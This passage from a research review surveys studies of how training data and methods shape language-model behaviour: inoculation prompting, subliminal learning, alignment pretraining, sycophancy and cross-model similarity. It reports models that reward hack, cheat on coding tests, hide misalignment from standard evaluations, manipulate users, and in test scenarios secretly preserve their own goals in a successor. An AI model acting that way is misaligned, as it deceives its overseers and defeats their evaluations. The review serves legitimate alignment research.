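The effect of a prompt also depended on what the model had learned before. Tan and colleagues first taught a model that "Bob" spoke Spanish and "Alice" wrote in capitals, then trained it on Spanish answers in capitals. During this second stage, telling the model that it was Bob worked about as well as telling it that it spoke Spanish. Telling it that it was Alice had a weaker and less consistent effect. Without the first stage, the model would not already have associated Bob with Spanish, so the same final dataset could have different effects on models with different histories.

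Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned a small model on programs that passed one visible test by cheating. When the training prompts asked for code that worked only on that test, the model later wrote more correct programs and cheated less than a model trained without that request. Unrelated instructions worked much worse. In a different task, changing the first word of an instruction from "Behave" to "Respond" greatly reduced its effect.

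### What inoculation leaves behind

Dubiński and colleagues found that inoculation can hide misbehaviour from standard tests. They trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the "malicious, evil assistant" prompt. The trained model behaved well without a prompt but gave misaligned answers when told to be direct and honest. The same instruction did not produce misaligned answers in the original model or in one trained on secure code.

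Who wrote the training answers mattered as well. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions, using an inoculation prompt that asked for wrong answers. They trained some models on GPT-4.1's own wrong answers and others on Qwen3-32B's wrong answers to the same questions. When the researchers used the inoculation prompt again during testing, 11.6% of answers to unrelated questions were misaligned in the models trained on GPT-4.1's answers, compared with 21.6% in those trained on Qwen3-32B's. The two sets of training answers were not identical, so this is a difference in data, but a reviewer who checked only that the answers were wrong could not have told the sets apart.

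Jose and Stastny tried giving a model permission to reward hack before reinforcement learning instead of during it. They fine-tuned Llama on about 56,000 synthetic documents (about 200 million tokens) that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model then described hacking favourably, even when someone argued against it. But after learning to hack, it scored higher for misalignment (between 0.37 and 0.55) than the models that had received no permission.

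A different set of documents worked as intended. They linked reward hacking to consequentialism, the view that an action's outcomes determine whether it is right, and the model gave more consequentialist answers to ethical questions once it had learned to hack. Jose and Stastny suggest that documents can create a new association more easily than they can override one from pretraining. They tested only one model and relatively little text, so more extensive training might succeed. Still, anyone who had interviewed the first model before reinforcement learning would probably have predicted its later behaviour incorrectly.

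### Learning a preference from numbers

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues discovered subliminal learning, in which a student model acquires a teacher model's traits from apparently unrelated data. In a typical experiment, the researchers tell the teacher that it loves cats and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any answer containing anything but numbers, fine-tune the student on the rest, and ask for its favourite animal. The student often becomes much more likely to say "cat".

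A toy model shows how this could happen. Suppose a teacher network and a student network each have two weights, a and b, which start at 0. Each network's output on number tasks equals a + b, and the strength of its preference for cats equals a. Training the teacher to prefer cats raises its a to 1, which also raises its number output to 1. The student then trains only to match that number output. Gradient descent raises the student's a and b equally until each is 0.5, so the student gains half the teacher's preference for cats. In a network with different starting weights, the number output might depend on other weights, and learning to match it would then not affect the preference for cats.

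Cloud and colleagues proved a general result about this. Let Δ be a small change to the weights that turns the starting model into the teacher, and let J be a table of how strongly each weight affects each number output. The teacher's outputs then differ from the starting model's by about JΔ. With a squared-error loss, one step of training on those outputs changes the student's weights in the direction J<sup>T</sup>JΔ. The overlap between the two changes is

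Δ · J<sup>T</sup>JΔ = |JΔ|²

A square cannot be negative, so the student's first step never points away from the teacher's change. The step points partly towards that change unless the change has no effect on the number outputs. If the student starts from different weights, it has a different J, so the expression is no longer a square and the overlap can be positive or negative.

*Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) shows that a small enough training step brings the student closer to the teacher whenever the overlap is positive. But *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) notes that the theorem covers only the first step from a shared start. It does not guarantee that the student will keep moving closer to the teacher over a whole training run, especially if the teacher has moved far from the starting model.

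### How much the shared start matters

Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models with different starting points. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports a similar result for the skill of counting letters. Its teacher learned to do this with 97.6% accuracy and then answered unrelated questions. A student based on the same model counted letters better after training on those answers, though still far less accurately than the teacher. A student based on a different model reached 9.5% accuracy, compared with 9.3% for a control.

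Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested more combinations and found that a shared start is not strictly necessary. They trained many pairs of small Pythia models, with about 160 million weights each, on number lists. They counted how often a student became more likely to name the teacher's favourite animal than any of the control models:

| What teacher and student had in common | Students above every control | Median increase among those students |
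|---|---|---|
| The whole pretrained model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Data order, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

Chance could not explain the results in any row, but sharing the starting weights made transfer much more common and usually stronger. But when students learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, pairs from the same model had no consistent advantage.

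Researchers also disagree about how the signal passes from teacher to student. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) compares the teacher to a random network that turns a preference into meaningless changes in the numbers, which only a matching student can decode. This would explain why shuffling the numbers removed most of the effect in some larger models. Tang and colleagues instead generated new lists that preserved only how often each number appeared at the start of the teacher's answers. These lists kept 40–92% of the effect in Pythia, but only 5–36% in another family of models. At least some of the signal can be a simple pattern in the data, even if a person reading the numbers would not recognise it as a preference for cats.

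Results from Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) suggest that the effect is fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, they argue that it depends on LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small addition to the network and leaves the original weights unchanged. They found that transfer was strongest with additions of moderate size and disappeared when they trained all the weights. Tang and colleagues later produced transfer while training all the weights of a Pythia model, so LoRA is not essential. Nief and colleagues also found that transfer depended on the prompt. One student named wolves in 50.4% of answers under the prompt used in training, but in 12.9% with no prompt, against an original rate of 8.9%.

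Subliminal learning is the clearest counterexample to the narrower claim. Two student models can train on identical number lists and acquire different preferences because they started from different weights. Those starting weights could be treated as a product of earlier data, but Tang and colleagues also compared models that had seen the same pretraining data in the same order and differed in their random initial weights. Random initial weights are part of the development method and are not data in any ordinary sense.

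### Pretraining on text about AI

Language models learn from a great deal of writing about AI, including stories of machines that turn against people. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether this writing affects how models behave. They trained four models with 6.9 billion weights on about 550 billion tokens each and varied only the material about AI. For two of the models, synthetic documents about AI systems in high-stakes situations made up about 1% of the text.

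The researchers then gave each model scenarios with two options, one of which was misaligned. For example, a model designing its successor could make it follow the official goals or secretly preserve its own. Some scenarios matched those in the synthetic documents, and others did not:

| Text about AI in pretraining | Misaligned choices in matching scenarios | Misaligned choices in other scenarios |
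|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amount | 45% | 40% |
| Most of it removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

All four models then went through the same supervised fine-tuning and preference training. When a prompt asked the finished models to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model with extra documents about aligned AI chose the misaligned option 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model, so much of the benefit survived. The model with extra documents about misaligned AI also chose the misaligned option less often than the ordinary model, so the earlier harm from those documents had not lasted. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to remove in post-training.

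The documents did not need to be present throughout pretraining. Adding 500 million tokens of them in a short final stage gave a rate of 15.2% after post-training, compared with 13.2% when about 5.5 billion tokens were spread over the whole process. The effects of Lu and colleagues' final window of safety text also lasted through preference training. However, Tice and colleagues trained only one model for each condition, and they tested the models on two-option questions, which are much simpler than acting in the world. The documents also did not prevent emergent misalignment when Tice and colleagues later trained models on narrowly harmful data.

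Other attempts have had less lasting effects. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, trained a model on documents that associated AI with compassion for animals. It scored 77% on a test of compassionate reasoning, compared with 40% after training on questions and answers, but the advantage disappeared after training on 5,000 unrelated examples. The comparison was also uneven, because the documents provided about 27 times as many relevant tokens. Jose and Stastny report that OpenAI researchers likewise found that benefits often faded after training for reasoning or in more realistic tests.

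In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) studied how easily later training could reverse the effects of such documents. They trained one model on documents about following a fair-minded charter and another on documents about making as much profit as possible. They then fine-tuned both on the same 8,192 decisions about which ships to choose for imaginary trading voyages. In these decisions, the most profitable choice also followed the charter. When the two later conflicted, the models behaved differently because of the documents they had read earlier: the first followed the charter 90% of the time, and the second chose profit 92% of the time.

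But when Baines and colleagues replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples with decisions that favoured profit over the charter, the first model followed the charter only 13% of the time. It still described and endorsed the charter about as often as before, so asking about its principles would not have revealed the change.

In a further experiment with another model, Baines and colleagues used the same kind of ambiguous decisions but changed the learning algorithm. After supervised fine-tuning, a model that had read about the charter followed it 34% more often than a control model did. After reinforcement learning without written reasoning, the difference was only 8%. This is some evidence against the reply that the earlier documents also count as data, and that a complete record of everything the models had read would therefore predict the result.

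## Comparisons of released models that were trained differently

Most of the experiments so far used small models or models that researchers had altered for the experiment. The models people use went through longer training with more stages. Anyone can ask models from several developers the same questions and compare the answers, but the developers' methods usually differed in many ways. These comparisons are easiest to interpret when the models started from the same pretrained weights.

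### Same base, different weaknesses

Language models often give up an answer when a user disagrees, even if the user offers no new evidence. Researchers call this *sycophancy*. Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, followed it through 741 checkpoints from 30 lineages in 10 model families. A lineage is the path from pretraining to one released model. Each test was a short conversation:

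1. The user describes something they did and asks whether it was morally wrong or acceptable. In one story, the narrator puts peanuts in cookies for a friend because the friend has a deadly nut allergy.
2. The researchers write the model's first answer themselves, so that every checkpoint starts from the same verdict. They run each story once with "wrong" and once with "acceptable".
3. The user states an opinion, challenges the answer ("Are you sure?") or makes a neutral remark.
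4. The model gives a second verdict, and the researchers record the probability that it switches.

Models also switch without pressure, so the neutral remark serves as a control. At the end of the first stage of pretraining, OLMo-3 7B switched 46% of the time after a neutral remark. Huang and Cai therefore counted only the extra switching that followed disagreement.

Most lineages already showed sycophancy before post-training, which then raised or lowered their average sycophancy by a median of 11 percentage points. In OLMo-3 7B, the extra answer switching after an opposing opinion rose from 24 to 59 points soon after the developers added instruction-style data late in pretraining. In the first Apertus 8B model, this switching stayed low until supervised fine-tuning, even though the pretraining data also contained instruction-style text. A summary of the data would therefore not have been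 enough to predict when the behaviour appeared.

Two models can switch equally often on average but on different questions. Huang and Cai tested how well an earlier or related model predicts which of 240 stories a released model yields on. They first made the prediction from the other model's answers without pressure, then added its responses to pressure. Their score is

1 − (squared error with the responses to pressure) / (squared error without them)

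A score of 0 means that the responses to pressure added nothing, and 1 means that they made the prediction perfect. The researchers calculated the errors on stories that they had left out when fitting the prediction. The table gives the scores for stated opinions. A "sibling" is a model that came from the same base through different post-training:

| Released model | Base | Own supervised fine-tuning checkpoint | Own preference-training checkpoint | Best sibling |
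|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3 7B Instruct | 0.15 | 0.46 | 0.92 | 0.11 |
| OLMo-3 7B Think | 0.09 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.14 |
| OLMo-3 32B Instruct | 0.04 | 0.41 | 0.93 | 0.17 |
| OLMo-3 32B Think | 0.14 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.21 |
| Tülu-3 8B | 0.03 | 0.44 | 0.85 | 0.19 |
| Tülu-3 70B | −0.01 | 0.69 | 0.98 | 0.44 |

Hermes-3 and Meta's own chat model both began as Llama 3.1 8B. In the peanut story, Hermes-3's probability of switching rose from 12% to 94% when the user disagreed, while that of Meta's model rose only from 49% to 60%.

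The high scores for preference-training checkpoints are unsurprising because they are nearly finished versions of the released models, but they can still be useful to an auditor. Huang and Cai listed the 20% of stories on which Tülu-3 70B yielded most. A list made from its preference-training checkpoint was 90% correct, compared with 50% for a list made from a sibling and 20% for a random choice.

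The low scores for siblings and bases are more informative about the development method, because they show that a shared base does not give two models the same weaknesses. The result held when the researchers changed the order of the answer options or the format of the conversation, and when they used factual claims instead of moral stories. But the scores exclude whatever can be predicted from a model's answers without pressure. In a typical released model, those answers explained 71% of the variation in how it responded to one opposing opinion about the moral stories, so siblings may have more in common than a score of 0.2 suggests.

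Five OLMo-3 models were an exception. Their developers applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model, without supervised fine-tuning, and the base model predicted their patterns much better, with scores from 0.33 to 0.94 across all kinds of pressure. This fits Shenfeld and colleagues' finding that reinforcement learning tends to change a model less than supervised fine-tuning does. But OLMo-2 32B acquired most of its final pattern during reinforcement learning, so we can't reliably predict how much a model will change from the type of algorithm alone.

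Huang and Cai did not have repeated runs of the same post-training with different seeds. Models from two such runs might also yield on different stories, just as the copies of BERT with different seeds made different mistakes. The study therefore shows that sibling models differ, but not how much of the difference comes from choices a developer could describe in advance. Huang and Cai also point out that training data, objectives, training length and model size changed together, so they could tell where in training a change occurred but not what caused it.

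### Similar answers to open questions

Other studies emphasise how similar models from different developers are. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested more than 70 models and reported detailed results for 25. They asked each model 100 questions with many possible good answers, 50 times each, and converted the answers into lists of numbers to measure how similar their meanings were. On this measure, where 1 means identical, the average similarity between two models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for answers to unrelated questions. Some models also used the same phrases. When asked to describe a range of phone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our".

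Comparing answers to the same question with answers to unrelated questions can overstate repetition, however, because any two answers about phone cases will share a topic and some vocabulary. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) used 43 of the original models to compare answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same question. The median similarity was still 0.70 to 0.72, about the same as the lowest average between two models in the original study. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs scored above 0.8, which Jiang and colleagues had treated as a sign of repetition, compared with 61% of pairs of answers from a single model. The models' answers were repetitive, but less so than the first comparison suggested.

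Jiang and colleagues also took the 50 most similar answers to each question and counted how many of the 25 models had written them. The average was about eight. It would be one if every model had its own distinct style, and Schaeffer and colleagues calculated that it would be about 22 if all the models wrote alike.

Differently trained models give very similar answers to some questions. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for a metaphor about time, and 80.5% of the 750 answers compared it to a river. But answers about time were among the least varied of the 12 topics they tried. People have also compared time to a river since antiquity, so models trained by many different methods could have learned the metaphor from human writing. When the researchers asked for less predictable metaphors, the most common idea's share across the 12 topics fell from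 48% to about 35% of the answers they could classify.

Neither study had a reliable sample of human answers for comparison, but *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) cites one that did. In that study, Wenger and Kenett found that language models' answers to creative tasks resembled each other much more than people's answers did. Human writing therefore does not seem to explain all of the similarity.

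### Shared mistakes

Because accurate models must often agree on the right answers, Kim and colleagues looked only at multiple-choice questions that both models in a pair got wrong, and measured how often they chose the same wrong option:

| Source of the answers | Number of models | Average agreement | Agreement from random wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 42.3% | 12.7% |
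| Helm leaderboard | 71 | 60% | 33.3% |

Random choice is again a low baseline for agreement, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. Suppose a question has three wrong options, and models that get it wrong choose one of them 70% of the time and each of the others 15% of the time. Two such models choosing independently would agree on 53.5% of their shared mistakes. Much of the agreement could therefore come from the questions.

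Agreement also varied widely between pairs of models. Two related Llama models agreed on 97% of their shared mistakes. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 agreed on 99.87%, over roughly 3,000 questions, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them. Such close agreement would be very unlikely if the two companies had trained their models independently.

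Kim and colleagues then estimated which features of a pair of models went with higher agreement. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, sharing a developer added 6.6 percentage points and sharing a base architecture added 7.6. On Helm, sharing a developer added only 2.2 points. Agreement was about 13.5 points higher on Helm, and 5 points higher on the Hugging Face leaderboard, when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average.

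More accurate models made more similar mistakes on both Helm and the Hugging Face leaderboard. Accuracy was associated with a larger increase in similarity than a shared developer was on Helm, but a slightly smaller one on the Hugging Face leaderboard. We would expect mistakes to become more similar with accuracy if differences between methods matter less in more capable models, as the Platonic Representation Hypothesis suggests for internal representations. But the most accurate models may also have the most similar training, and Kim and colleagues could not separate the two explanations because they had no record of the training data.

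### Preferences that converge

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) found a similar trend in models' stated preferences. They repeatedly asked 18 open and 5 proprietary models which of two possible events they would prefer, using a list of 500 that included receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the right to own property. For each model, they then calculated the set of event scores that best fitted its choices. More capable models had more similar scores, including models from different families. A separate test using 150 US policy proposals found that most models also had similar political preferences.

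Mazeika and colleagues suspect that the models converge because developers pretrain them on overlapping data, but they did not test this by changing the data. Measurement error could also produce part of the trend. They found that less capable models chose less consistently, so more capable models could appear to converge simply because their answers are less random. If two models had identical preferences, the correlation between their scores would be only 0.5 if random variation made up half of the variation in each model's scores, and 0.9 if it made up a tenth.

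Asking a model to choose between "A" and "B" is also a narrow test of its values. In Baines and colleagues' experiment, a model kept endorsing its charter after it had largely stopped following it. Two models that state similar preferences could likewise act differently.

### Different conduct under pressure

*Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, February 2026) tested how 24 models from nine developers act when good behaviour has a downside. It used 904 simulated situations, many with several rounds of conversation. For example, a user with a flawed business plan might claim special expertise to make the model withdraw its criticism. Another AI model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored each response from 1 to 5, and 4 or more counted as a pass.

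The average score was about 3.7, but individual models ranged from 2.92 to 4.66. Of the 276 possible pairs of models, 216 had significantly different scores. Pass rates averaged about 64% and varied widely between developers:

| Developer | Models tested | Pass rates |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 3 | 80–90% |
| OpenAI | 4 | 64–87% |
| Google | 4 | 61–71% |
| xAI | 1 | 67% |
| Moonshot | 1 | 67% |
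| DeepSeek | 1 | 66% |
| Alibaba | 4 | 53–66% |
| Meta | 3 | 51–57% |
| Mistral | 3 | 43–49% |

These results count against the idea that all current methods for building a capable language model lead to much the same behaviour. However, how much the models differed depended on the type of behaviour tested. The best and worst models were only 0.80 points apart in tests of whether they accept human oversight, but 2.46 points apart in tests of whether they manipulate users. A study that tested only acceptance of oversight would have found the models fairly similar.

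Petrova and Burden did not compare training methods. Knowing who developed a model would clearly help to predict its score, but developers differ in much more than their training methods. OpenAI's four models, which also differed in age and size, had very different pass rates. Models that did well in one area tended to do well in others, and their general level of performance correlated at 0.72 with a separate measure of capability. The differences in scores could therefore come from safety training, general capability or both. Petrova and Burden suggest that proprietary models scored higher than open ones because their developers invested more in alignment, but they had no data on that investment.

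The choice of judge is a further complication because Claude models, which belong to the same family as the judge, took the two highest places. Petrova and Burden found little sign that the judge favoured its own family, and its scores for 50 conversations correlated at 0.84 with those of human raters. However, the judge and the raters often gave different reasons for a low score.

*ContextAdapt* (Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, 2026) comes closer to comparing training approaches. It tested 12 models on 107 professional dilemmas about honesty, autonomy and confidentiality. The correct response depended on the profession. For instance, medical guidance lets a doctor withhold information that would seriously harm the patient, while a lawyer's first duty of honesty is to the court. On average, 95.9% of the recommended actions were appropriate, but the share of answers that justified the action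 with the right professional rule ranged from 25.6% to 76.9% across models.

The models therefore made nearly the same recommendations but gave very different reasons for them. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi found no simple ordering of the models by size or training approach. This is weak evidence that the approach doesn't matter, because its published label covers only a small part of how a company develops a model. For example, Anthropic uses Constitutional AI, which trains a model with written principles, but a comparison of its models with other companies' models would also reflect every other difference between the companies.

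### The problem of shared causes

Most large language models use some version of the transformer architecture, learn from large collections of web text and go through similar kinds of post-training. If they behave alike, that is not strong evidence that the development method makes little difference, because similar methods would probably produce similar systems even if the method had a very large influence on behaviour. The evidence would be strong if the methods were very different.

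Some models from different organisations start from the same weights. The versions of Tülu-3 and Hermes-3 that Huang and Cai compared, for example, were both built on Meta's Llama 3.1. DeepSeek's R1-Distill 70B began as Llama 3.3, which Meta had already turned into a chat model. Developers can also distil another company's model, or unintentionally train on its outputs, which have spread across the web. Jiang and colleagues mention shared data and contamination with AI-written text as possible reasons for the similar answers, but say the causes are unclear because companies keep training details private.

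Shared causes also reduce how much a large sample can tell us. Suppose researchers want to estimate how common a behaviour is among all the methods people could use to build a capable AI. If the results for any two of their n models have a correlation of ρ, the average for the whole sample is only as informative as the average for

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independently developed models. With 25 models and a correlation of 0.5, this is fewer than two. Nobody knows the true correlation, but testing many more models of the same kind would not solve the problem.

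Differences between models are just as hard to explain, because two companies' models may differ in data, size, post-training and random seed. A chatbot may also have hidden instructions or filters that are not part of the network. Developers also choose which version to release, so the public never sees the versions that failed the developers' tests. This selection could make released models more alike on common tests than their training methods are.

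Comparing a model before and after post-training removes some of these uncertainties. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) does this with two versions of Llama 3.1 8B that have the same architecture, so differences in their behaviour show the combined effect of all of Meta's post-training. The training of the GPT and Claude models in the same study is not public, so the author could only infer its effects from their behaviour.

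*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) makes the same kind of comparison using a collection of psychology experiments. Base models behaved more like the human participants with each generation. Post-training made models less like them in every area of psychology tested, and the effect was larger in newer generations. One likely reason is that base models learn to imitate people's predictable reasoning errors, which later training for correct answers removes. Here, knowing that a model has been post-trained does help predict its behaviour, although the comparison cannot show which part of post-training is responsible.
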